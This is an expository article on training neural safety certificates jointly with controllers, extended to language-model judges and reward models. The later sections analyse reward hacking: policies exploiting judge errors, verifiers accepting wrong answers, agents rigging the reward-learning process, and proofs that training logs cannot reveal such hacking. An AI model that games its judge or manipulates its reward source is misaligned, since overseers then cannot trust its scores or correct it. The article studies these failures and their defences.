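# Risks of training safety certificates jointly with the policies they certify

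## Certificates, policies and what it means to train them together

A safety certificate is a mathematical function that proves something about a controlled machine, for example that a drone returns to its hover point or that a car never leaves its lane. The proof holds only if the function satisfies a short list of inequalities at every state in some region. For most of the twentieth century, engineers constructed these functions by hand. Since the late 2010s they have increasingly used neural networks, often training the certificate in the same process as the controller. Developers of language models do something related when they train a model against scores from a second model, and some keep updating the second model during the run. In both cases the certificate or score is meant to check the system, but joint training lets each influence the other.

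### Systems and policies

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule. Its state x consists of the numbers that describe that condition, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. A control input u, such as the torque of a motor, affects how the state changes. The rule is a function f, where f(x, u) is the state's rate of change if time is continuous, or the next state if time runs in steps.

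A policy π maps the state x to an input u = π(x). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and one policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The policy can influence how the room warms and cools but cannot change the underlying physics. Once the policy is fixed, the starting temperature determines everything that follows. Engineers call this combination of system and policy the closed loop.

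### What a certificate proves

The oldest kind of certificate dates from the late nineteenth century. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions with respect to a target state:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V decreases along every trajectory of the closed loop until the system reaches the target.

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, compares V to energy, since a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. If V never rises but may stop falling, the system stays near its target but may not reach it.

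Suppose a better heating policy halves the gap x between the room and its target temperature every ten minutes. Take V(x) = x². This function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls from x² to x²/4 over ten minutes. The three conditions hold for every x, so we know without running any simulations that the room approaches its target from any starting temperature.

In practice engineers usually establish the conditions only inside a bounded region, and a trajectory could leave that region while V is still falling. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) deals with this in the usual way. It finds the smallest value that V takes just outside the region and keeps only the states inside the region where V is lower. To leave the region from one of these states, the system would have to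 raise V to that value, which the third condition rules out. These states form the certified set, which can be much smaller than the region.

A barrier function B proves safety, which is a different property from returning to a target. In the version that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, use, the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system may start.
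- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Along trajectories, dB/dt ≤ −β(B(x)), where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0.

The certified set is the set of states with B(x) ≤ 0, and the last line prevents the system from leaving it. On the boundary, where B = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so B cannot increase and the system cannot cross. Deeper inside, B is negative and the bound is looser, so the system may move towards the boundary, but only at a speed that falls to zero as it gets there.

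Experiments by Jin and colleagues show why the distinction matters. They first trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart with only a Lyapunov-like certificate. All five simulated trajectories moved toward the target, but four passed through the unsafe region. After they added a barrier function to the training, trajectories from the same starting states reached the target without entering the unsafe region.

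A contraction metric is a certificate for systems that must follow a moving reference path, such as a vehicle on a route. It defines a distance between neighbouring trajectories that shrinks exponentially under the policy, which proves that the system converges to any path it can physically follow.

All these proofs concern f, the model of the room. If f leaves out an open window, even a flawless certificate does not guarantee safety in the real room.

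### From inequalities to a training loss

Finding a certificate is hard, and there was long no general method for it. Neural networks offer a flexible family of candidate functions, but the standard way to train them is to reduce a single number by gradient descent, and "for every state" is not a number. Dawson and colleagues describe the usual translation. Write each condition as a requirement that some quantity c(x) be at most zero. For the decrease of a Lyapunov function in stepwise time, that quantity is V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x), the change in V over one step. Then sample a large number N of states and charge a penalty equal to the size of each violation:

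L = Σᵢ αᵢ · (1/N) Σⱼ max(cᵢ(xⱼ), 0)

This is the certificate loss, where i runs over the conditions, j runs over the sampled states, and the engineer picks the weights αᵢ by trial and error. A condition adds nothing to the loss at states where it holds.

A low training loss does not guarantee a valid certificate, for two reasons. First, the loss covers only the sampled states, so even a loss of zero is, as Dawson and colleagues stress, only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. Second, the loss is an average, which can be small even when one term is not. *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) reports an example of the second problem in systems subject to random disturbances, where the certificate must decrease in expectation. In one run, the training loss was low and the decrease condition held everywhere except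 at a single point in a corner of the state space. That violation made the certificate invalid, and further training was unlikely to fix it because both networks would have had to change their behaviour across the entire space.

The order of averaging also matters. Jin and colleagues average the values before cutting off the negative part, so states that satisfy a condition with margin to spare can cancel out a violation elsewhere. They state that minimising this quantity does not guarantee a valid certificate, and they add a separate verification step. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) draws the same conclusion about a barrier trained with soft penalties, and adds a monitor that checks for violations while the system runs. By contrast, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotone networks, whose structure constrains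 how their outputs respond to their inputs. Combined with these networks, its loss functions do guarantee a valid barrier certificate when their value is exactly zero, unlike an ordinary sampled loss with an ordinary network.

The usual remedy is a checker, a program that tries to prove that the inequalities hold over a whole region or find a state that violates one, called a counterexample. Many methods add counterexamples to the training data and continue training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used this method on an inverted pendulum. With a plain network as the certificate, they needed 5.4 rounds of training and checking on average before the checker accepted the result. One round was enough in all five runs when they used a network built to satisfy the positivity condition automatically and stay between fixed upper and lower bounds.

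### Using the same loss on the policy

The certificate loss depends on the policy, because the policy determines where the system goes next. The gradient of the loss therefore shows how to change the weights of both V and π. Joint training means updating both in one process, each using the current version of the other. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's algorithm, every training step computes the loss on a batch of states, then adjusts first the policy and then the certificate to reduce it.

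V is like a landscape with the target at its lowest point. A penalty at some state means that the policy has moved the system uphill. Training can reduce the penalty by updating the policy so that the path goes downhill, or by updating V, which reshapes the landscape so that the same path counts as downhill. Either correction can be right, since early in training V is usually a poor description of even a good policy. The loss alone does not show whether the policy or V was wrong.

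Dawson and colleagues distinguish three settings in which engineers train a policy alongside its certificate. The settings differ in what constrains the policy besides the certificate.

In the imitation setting, an expert controller already exists, but it may be too slow to run on the machine itself. The training loss adds a penalty when the policy departs from the expert's choices. For example, *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) combines imitation accuracy with Lyapunov and barrier penalties in one weighted loss.

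The setting with a reward plus a certificate has no expert, but it has a task score to maximise, and the certificate loss is an extra term in the reinforcement learning objective. Reinforcement learning usually assumes no knowledge of f. Without f, engineers cannot compute the change in V and must estimate it from observed trajectories.

In the certificate-only setting, the certificate loss is the only training signal for both the policy network and the certificate network. According to Dawson and colleagues, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) was the first to train a policy and a Lyapunov certificate together, and it did so in this setting.

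### Why engineers train both at once

The simplest reason to train a certificate and a policy together is that a certificate applies to one particular policy. Jin and colleagues point out that a barrier function learned without regard to the policy may stop being valid once the policy controls the system. Also, if a finished policy is unsafe, no valid certificate for it exists, so a method that can only adjust the certificate will fail. Joint training can repair the policy while learning the certificate.

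A second attraction is that the certificate's constraints can directly guide the controller's updates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives this as its motive for learning controller and certificate together. This training signal requires no human labels, since a computer can calculate the constraint violation at any sampled state. Dawson and colleagues add that even a certificate that is never verified can provide useful supervision for a policy.

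Results have also encouraged joint training. According to the survey, Chang and colleagues obtained a larger certified region by optimising the certificate and controller together than by keeping a standard controller fixed. Sum-of-squares programming, an older technique, handles only polynomial dynamics and loses its main computational advantage when it searches for both a certificate and a controller at once.

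The case is weaker than this list suggests. Žikelić and colleagues compared joint training with certifying a fixed policy. They trained policies by ordinary reinforcement learning for varying lengths of time, then searched for a certificate with the policy either frozen or free to change.

| Rounds of policy pre-training | Certified, policy frozen | Certified, policy trainable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
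| 30 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Training the policy along with the certificate, instead of keeping it fixed, made the difference between success and failure in 3 of 40 cases. The quality of the starting policy mattered far more, and neither approach worked without pre-training. These results come from a single two-dimensional benchmark, so the exact proportion deserves little weight. But Ledesma Martin and Pauli also report that joint training from random weights often fails. They first train the controller to copy a standard linear one, then fit the certificate to that controller, and then train both together.

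### Judges of language models

A language model is also a policy in the sense used above, with a prompt as the state and a response as the action. But an engineer cannot write down anything like f or an unsafe set for it, and there is no formula for a helpful answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes tasks like this as ones where response quality "cannot be directly validated against ground truth". Developers therefore use a judge, a model or rule that scores the policy's outputs.

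The most common judge is a reward model. Lambert explains how developers train one. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model r gives each response a score, and the probability that it assigns to the human choice is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

A lead of two points thus corresponds to a probability of about 88 per cent. Training raises this probability across all the comparisons. The reward model then replaces the fixed reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning, and training the policy pushes up the scores the reward model gives it. Newer judges write a critique before they decide, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes, and some apply a rubric, a list of criteria for the specific prompt.

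The formula uses only the difference between two of the reward model's scores, so adding five to every score does not change the result. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, unlike the zero of a barrier function, which separates states the system can safely occupy from states it must avoid.

The comparisons are human opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A judge's score is therefore an estimate, and a bad score for a good answer is the kind of error expected occasionally. A certificate, by contrast, is a checkable claim that one counterexample refutes.

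*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. It separates guarantees that limit false acceptance whatever strategy the prover uses from guarantees about average error over some distribution of tasks. A valid certificate gives the first kind, within its region and its model of the system, while a judge's accuracy on a test set gives the second. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that formal soundness does not automatically carry over when the verifier is a language model with fixed weights, since the model may reject valid answers or miss flawed arguments near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts fell to near chance.

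A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to its reliability during training, because training moves the policy from typical responses towards ones that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Exploitation is a rise in the score that comes from the judge's errors, and it can occur even if the judge never changes.

### The question of the reference

Joint training can also lower the loss by flattening the certificate, without improving the policy. Suppose a policy lets a system's distance from its target, x, grow by 20 per cent at every step, and the candidate certificate is V(x) = p·x². V then rises by 0.44·p·x² per step. At x = 1, the penalty for this rise is 0.44 if p = 1 and 0.0044 if p = 0.01. Reducing p from 1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the loss a hundredfold, while the system moves away from its target as fast as before. The gradient that should correct the policy shrinks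 by the same factor.

An engineer who looked only at the loss curve would see steady progress, but a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a false claim, would reject the flattened certificate because 0.0044 is still above zero. To discourage flat Lyapunov functions, Ledesma Martin and Pauli include a term that requires V to grow with distance from the target.

Training with a judge lacks even that safeguard. Suppose developers retrain a reward model during a run and the policy's average score rises by two points. Adding two points to every score would leave the reward model's training loss unchanged, so the rise may not reflect better responses. New human comparisons would at least tie the ranking of responses to human preferences. If the new training labels come from the reward model's earlier verdicts or from the policy, nothing outside those two models determines which response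 should score higher.

Co-adaptation is the general term for changes that make a policy and its certificate or judge fit each other, whether or not the property of interest holds. Some co-adaptation is the purpose of joint training, since a certificate has to fit its policy. Checking that a good fit also means the property holds requires a reference that neither of the two can change, either a proof that covers every state or labels that come from neither of them. Without such a reference, the two could adapt to each other until approval no longer indicates safety.

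## What mathematical analysis says about joint training

A barrier function whose inequalities hold at every state proves safety however it was obtained, so adapting the certificate and policy closely to each other does no harm in itself. The hard part is knowing that the inequalities hold everywhere. No comparable proof exists for judges of language models, and the theory about them concerns where joint training tends to lead and how far outside labels can correct it.

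### A valid barrier proves safety whatever its origin

A barrier function B must be at most zero wherever the system may start and positive at every unsafe state. For a system that moves in steps, B must also be at most zero at the next state f(x, π(x)) whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

The proof is by induction. The system starts at a state where B is at most zero. If B is at most zero after k steps, the last condition makes it at most zero after k + 1 steps. B is therefore never positive, and since it is positive at every unsafe state, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

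This argument depends only on the current B, f and π, so it is the same whether an engineer derived B by hand or training adjusted the policy to fit B. The same holds for Lyapunov functions because, as Dawson and colleagues point out, every Lyapunov function V yields a family of barrier functions, one for each level of V.

The proof does rest on five assumptions:

- The inequalities hold at every state, including those that nobody sampled.
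- The model f describes the real system.
- The engineer has marked the right states as unsafe. A barrier that keeps a drone off the walls proves nothing about people in the room.
- The certified set is large enough to be useful.
- The policy is still the one for which the inequalities hold.

Joint training can produce a barrier that is valid but nearly useless because its certified set has shrunk to a small area around the target. Shrinking the set is often an easier way to remove violations than improving the policy. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues therefore treat the size of the certified set as a measure of a certificate's quality. They warn that if engineers add a term for size to the training loss, the network may fit that term at the expense of the certificate's conditions.

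Any further training update to the policy after the check voids the proof. Control barrier functions require only that at every state some permitted input keeps B within its bound, which defines a set of allowed inputs for each state. The guarantee then covers any suitably smooth policy that always chooses from this set. An engineer can enforce this with a filter that replaces a forbidden input with the nearest allowed one, and can then retrain the policy behind the filter without a new certificate. The filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step of operation, and the certificate must still be valid at every state.

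### A flaw between the test points

A one-dimensional example shows how the first assumption can fail unnoticed. Let the next state be x + π(x), call every state with |x| above 1 unsafe, and take B(x) = |x| − 1 as the candidate barrier. Its certified set is the range from −1 to 1. The policy is π(x) = −0.5x, which halves the distance to zero at every step, except for x between 0.62 and 0.68, where a defect left by training makes π(x) = +0.5.

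An engineer tests the barrier on a grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At all 21 points the next state is x/2, so B at the next state is at most −0.5 and the test finds no violation. The grid points on either side of the defect, 0.6 and 0.7, move to 0.3 and 0.35. But 0.65 moves to 1.15, where B is 0.15 and the system is unsafe.

Random sampling does better here. The defect covers 0.06 of a range of length 2, or 3 per cent, so the probability that 100 fresh uniform samples all miss it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8 per cent. With 227 samples, the probability falls below 0.1 per cent. Simulating whole trajectories from random starting points does not improve the chance of finding the defect, because no safe state outside it leads into it.

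The chance that uniform sampling hits a defect falls quickly as the state gains dimensions. One of the survey's examples, a spacecraft that must hold its position near another, has a six-dimensional state. A defect that spans 3 per cent of the range in each dimension fills less than a billionth of that space. It would take about 950 million uniform samples to have an even chance of hitting it at least once.

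In the same example, the certificate can be repaired without changing the defective policy. The barrier B(x) = |x| − 0.6 is valid because every state within 0.6 of zero moves closer to zero, but it excludes 40 per cent of the original certified set to avoid a defect that occupies 3 per cent of it.

The 4.8 per cent figure applies only to samples that did not influence the policy or the certificate. Training samples do influence them, because training adjusts both to remove violations at those states. If an engineer tests a thousand candidate policies on the same 100 states, and each policy has a defect of this size in a different random place, about 48 will pass. Any of these that the engineer keeps will be defective despite showing no violations on the 100 states. Gradient descent searches far more than a thousand candidates, and it moves towards those with fewer violations on the training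 states.

Fresh samples also become weaker evidence if the engineer retrains after every failed test and tries again. Suppose each new policy again has a 3 per cent defect and is tested on a new draw of 100 states. Over 20 rounds, the chance that at least one defective policy would pass is about 62 per cent. A sound checker avoids both problems because it covers the states between the samples, though real checkers can contain errors.

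### When judge and policy share a goal

A barrier function B cannot meet its conditions by labeling every state safe. If B were −1 everywhere, every trajectory would satisfy the induction step, but B would fail the requirement to be positive at unsafe states. The engineer specifies those states before training, and training the two networks does not change them.

A judge has no such fixed point unless developers supply one. Let the judge give each response y a score r(y) between 0 and 1, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces y. The average score is

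J = Σ π(y) r(y)

Suppose training updates both the judge and the policy to raise J. A judge that gives every response a score of 1 then reaches J = 1, the highest possible value, however good or bad the policy is. The policy also stops learning. Its probabilities π(y) always sum to 1, so when every response scores the same, moving probability from one response to another leaves J unchanged, and the policy's gradient is zero.

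Joint training can go wrong well before that point. The derivative of J with respect to r(y) is π(y), so a judge with a separate score for each response raises the scores of common responses fastest. If the policy gives a bad answer 80 per cent of the time and a good one 20 per cent, the bad answer's score initially rises four times as fast. Until the scores reach their ceiling, the judge increasingly favours what the policy already does, and its scores drive the policy's updates. In experiments, judges trained on the same objective as the policy have collapsed in this way.

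### Outside labels reach only what the policy produces

The obvious correction is to train the judge to match outside labels instead. But labels cost money, and developers usually collect them on responses that the current policy generates. The judge's training loss is then an average over those responses, so errors on responses that the policy never produces do not affect it.

Suppose response A has a true quality of 0.6 and response B a true quality of 0.9, but the judge scores them 0.8 and 0.5. The policy learns to produce A, and labels on A bring its score down to 0.6. That is still higher than B's 0.5, so the policy keeps producing A and never finds the better response, even though the judge is now accurate on every response the policy produces. Overrated responses get corrected because the policy produces them and they are then labeled, while underrated responses are neither produced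 nor labeled.

A neural judge scores all responses with the same parameters, so correcting its score for one response shifts its scores for others. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this case as a game with a leader and a follower. The policy commits to a distribution of responses, and the reward model then refits to labels on them. A change in the policy affects its eventual score directly, by changing which responses the current reward model scores, and indirectly, by changing the data that determine the next reward model. Standard training follows the gradient of the direct effect and omits the gradient of the indirect one, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering.

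They show that the omitted part acts like an extra reward for each response:

effective reward = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

Here I(y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters if y received slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of change in those parameters that would raise the policy's average score. If the reward model minimises squared error against the true quality U(y), then I(y) contains the factor −(r(y) − U(y)). An overrated response therefore tends to receive a penalty, because producing it would lead to labels that lower the reward model's scores, and an underrated one tends to receive a bonus. A policy trained without this term learns to produce overrated responses, and refitting the reward model on them can reinforce the errors that gave them high scores. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse and propose adding an approximation of the missing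 term to the policy's training.

The derivation requires the reward model to have a unique best fit and to reach it between policy updates, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. The formula also suggests that the danger is greatest when the reward model cannot fit every label exactly. If it could, no labelled response would be overrated and the extra term would vanish. This agrees with the small-scale experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, in which collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true quality.

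*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It studies agents that do take into account how their behaviour affects the reward function they are learning, and finds that they may manipulate it. In the running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is worth 10 and is easier to do well in, while medicine is worth 1. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable because the agent's choice of action changes, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

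If both parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. The process is then uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An unriggable process can still be influenceable, however. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

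I think the two analyses are compatible, because they make different assumptions about the labels.

Gauthier and colleagues assume that every response has a fixed true quality, so the policy decides which responses get labels but not what the labels are. A child who chooses whom to ask decides both. Anticipating the judge's next update therefore helps when labels record fixed facts, but becomes dangerous when the policy can influence the labels themselves, for instance by persuading a human annotator.

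### Interlocking

Two learners can also trap each other without any manipulation, even when all the labels are correct. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes this problem in systems that must show which part of a text their prediction relies on. A selector picks one sentence, and a predictor guesses the label of the whole text from that sentence alone. Training rewards both for accurate predictions. The selector is like a policy, and the predictor is like a judge retrained on that policy's outputs, because it learns only from the sentences the selector picks.

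Suppose a text has two sentences and sentence 1 is the more informative. The paper gives these example payoffs, which both players receive and which equal the prediction loss with a minus sign:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1. But if the pair starts at −2, with both on sentence 2, switching alone would lower the selector's payoff to −10, because the predictor has not learned to use sentence 1. Switching alone would lower the predictor's payoff to −20. The −1 and −2 outcomes are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can improve by changing only its own choice.

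If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, a predictor fitted to sentence 1 has an average loss of 20 − 19p, and one fitted to sentence 2 has an average loss of 2 + 8p. The predictor does better with sentence 1 only when p exceeds 2/3. With the better predictor at each p, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Gradient descent starting at p = 0 would therefore have to increase the loss before it could reach the better solution at p = 1.

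The hill also appears with other payoffs. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selector's probabilities. The loss under the best predictor is the minimum of these linear functions, which is always concave. The paper proves concavity for the general problem and concludes that the training objective can have many poor local optima at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice. With sufficiently flexible networks, the global optimum is still the right one, but training may not reach it. The proposed remedy adds another predictor that takes a weighted mixture of all the sentences as input, so that the selector keeps receiving information about the ones it does not pick.

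### Majority votes

Some methods train language models without outside labels. The policy answers each prompt several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, so the policy's own outputs determine its reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that under this reward the probability of the policy's most frequent answer tends to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

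If only the most frequent answer y* earns a reward, the average reward is π(y*), so every small step of gradient ascent raises π(y*). The published proof then relies on the claim that a rising sequence with an upper bound must converge to that bound. This is not true in general, because the sequence can level off below the bound. A direct calculation closes the gap in the setting Zhang and colleagues consider, where every possible answer has its own adjustable weight. There the gradient is zero only when π(y*) is 0 or 1, and π(y*) starts above 0 and rises, so it converges to 1.

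The result ignores the penalty that real training usually applies for moving away from the initial model, and it assumes that the policy's most probable answer always wins the vote. With few samples, a less probable answer can win by chance. If a policy gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, the right answer wins about 21 per cent of votes among 15 samples. The result also ignores that a real network shares parameters between prompts, which makes other shortcuts possible. Zhang and colleagues note that a model could win every vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

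Majority voting can still raise accuracy, and the same proposition explains how. Imagine 100 questions with two possible answers each. The policy is right 60 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 40 per cent of the time on the other 30, for an average accuracy of 54 per cent. If training makes the policy always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70 per cent, but the policy now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues with a model of 3 billion parameters, a majority-vote method reached 67.8 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 67.4 per cent for a standard method trained on the correct answers. This result is compatible with the theory, which implies that the gain comes from questions on which the policy's most common answer was already right, and that the policy becomes more consistently wrong on the rest.

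### When reward rises and correctness falls

Many developers prefer a judge that relies on something outside the policy, such as a program that compares answers with a known solution or runs code against tests. Such a program is called a verifier, and training with one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Even a verifier that never changes may accept some wrong responses. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training makes these wrongly accepted responses more common.

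Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Its rate of change is

(1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q)

Joint training gains correctness as acceptance rises and loses it as errors make up more of the accepted responses. Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 60 per cent while the share of errors among accepted responses rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Correct responses then fall from 40 to 36 per cent of the total, even though the reward has risen. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

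They also trace what makes q grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the policy's parameters must move to raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The squared term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The other term, leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, learning to write code in the expected format might increase the probability of programs that merely pass the tests more than that of programs that solve the task.

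Suppose a policy has only three possible responses, and gives a correct response 20 per cent of the time, an accepted error 30 per cent and a rejected response 50 per cent. In the softmax model that Moya and colleagues use, both accepted responses become more common at first, but the error grows about twice as fast. At 20 per cent correct, 70 per cent accepted errors and 10 per cent rejected, the correct response becomes less common, although it still earns full reward. With so few rejected responses left, some of the error's increase in probability comes from the correct response.

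In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome also depended on the starting point. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the outset, correctness fell throughout. When 30 per cent were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10 per cent were wrong, it rose together with the reward. A judge that makes few errors on the initial policy's outputs may therefore do little damage, at least while the policy keeps producing outputs on which such errors are rare.

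### What training records cannot reveal

Reward can rise because the verifier accepts correct responses or because it accepts errors, and Moya and colleagues prove that training logs, however complete, cannot distinguish the two cases. Their proof compares two worlds with the same initial policy, verifier, prompts and random numbers. Every accepted response is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so training makes the same updates and produces the same next responses. By induction, the complete records are identical. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it will be wrong in one of them.

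By the same reasoning, no update based on the record alone is guaranteed to remove accepted errors. Two possible worlds can produce the same record even though the correct responses in one are the accepted errors in the other, so an update that suppresses errors in the first suppresses correct responses in the second. Monitors may still work in practice when they draw on knowledge from outside the record. For example, someone who knows what a program is supposed to do can read a logged response and see that it is wrong.

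Moya and colleagues assume a fixed verifier, but this induction also holds if developers update the judge using only earlier responses and its own earlier verdicts. The updated judge is then the same in both worlds, and so is everything that follows. Retraining a judge this way therefore cannot supply the missing information about correctness, however often developers repeat it.

### Correcting training with audits

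An audit reveals whether a particular accepted response is correct. The simplest way to use audits is to lower the probability of the errors they uncover. But responses share parameters, so this correction may also make correct responses less likely. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. The remaining part does not change the current rate at which acceptance grows. Since accepted responses are either correct or errors, any probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct responses.

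If the correction is stronger than the pressure from the verifier's reward, errors become less common and correct responses more common. Under further assumptions, the share of errors after training time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where λ is the strength that developers choose for the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on errors, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The influence of the initial share q(0) fades with time, but persistent pressure leaves a remainder. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, for instance, the bound settles at 5 per cent, and doubling λ would halve it.

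The guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted error the policy might produce and the correction stays effective throughout training. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors push training in roughly the same direction as the rest. Developers can also audit a random sample and weight each discovered error by one divided by its chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of the full correction, but the estimate is noisy when audits are very sparse.

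Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent with audits of every accepted response and 95.2 per cent with audits of a random quarter. The researchers deliberately included such errors in the initial training data, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a known flaw and how audits reverse it, but not how readily a model would discover the flaw by itself.

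The theorem assumes a fixed verifier and exact gradients. If the verifier changes during training, old audit labels remain true because they record whether a response is correct, not whether the verifier accepts it. But each update can make the verifier start accepting incorrect responses that no audit has covered, and the correction would have no information about these errors until developers audit again.

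## Control experiments in which the certificate is checked at every state

Audits reveal errors only in the responses they cover. For a small control system with a known model f, a sound checker can cover every state in a region, so the policy and certificate may adapt to each other freely. Researchers have used this approach since 2019 on pendulums, carts, wheeled vehicles and simulated drones. Later work found faults in some of the published guarantees, most of them caused by engineers giving the checker the wrong statement to prove.

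### A learner and a falsifier

Chang, Roohi and Gao, in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, divide the work between two programs. A learner adjusts the policy and the Lyapunov function V, and a falsifier looks for states where the result breaks a Lyapunov condition. The procedure has four steps:

1. The policy starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that treats the system as linear near its target. The network for V starts with random weights.
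2. The learner takes a sample of 500 or 1,000 states and computes the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt), plus V(0)². It lowers this sum by gradient descent on both V and the policy.
3. The falsifier searches the whole region for a state where V is not positive or does not decrease.
4. If the falsifier returns such states, they join the sample and the learner resumes. If it proves that none exist, the procedure stops.

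The guarantee depends on the falsifier never missing a violation. Chang and colleagues use dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers that is delta-complete, meaning it allows a small numerical error δ in only one direction. If dReal finds no violation, none exists, but a state it returns may only come within δ of a violation. Such false alarms lengthen training but cannot let a bad certificate pass, because the learner just adds the state to its sample and computes the loss there.

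V and its rate of change are both zero at the target, and close by they differ from zero by less than any fixed tolerance δ, so dReal would keep returning states from this area. The formula therefore excludes a small ball around the target, whose size depends on a number ε. Chang and colleagues set ε to 0.25 during training and to 0.04 or 0.01 for the final check. Excluding the ball weakens the guarantee slightly. Outside the ball, V always decreases, so the system must enter the ball and afterwards cannot leave the smallest level set of V that surrounds it, but the proof does not show that the system ever settles exactly at the target.

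Chang and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum (two state variables), a vehicle following a circular path (two), a two-link balancing robot (four) and a hovering ducted fan (six). The falsifier used less than 8 per cent of the total running time on every system. For the pendulum, the conditions held at all states within a distance of 6 from the upright position, apart from the excluded ball. The baseline regions were ellipses, with diameters of 6 and 0.1 for LQR and 1.75 and 1.2 for sum-of-squares programming. Across their examples, Chang and colleagues report certified sets 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of LQR.

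For the ducted fan and the robot, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so dReal proved a weaker statement. The sum-of-squares comparison is also puzzling, because the paper shows many pendulum trajectories leaving the sum-of-squares region, even though the pendulum was the only system on which the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's complete check. No trajectory can leave a valid certified set, so the plotted region cannot be one for the simulated policy.

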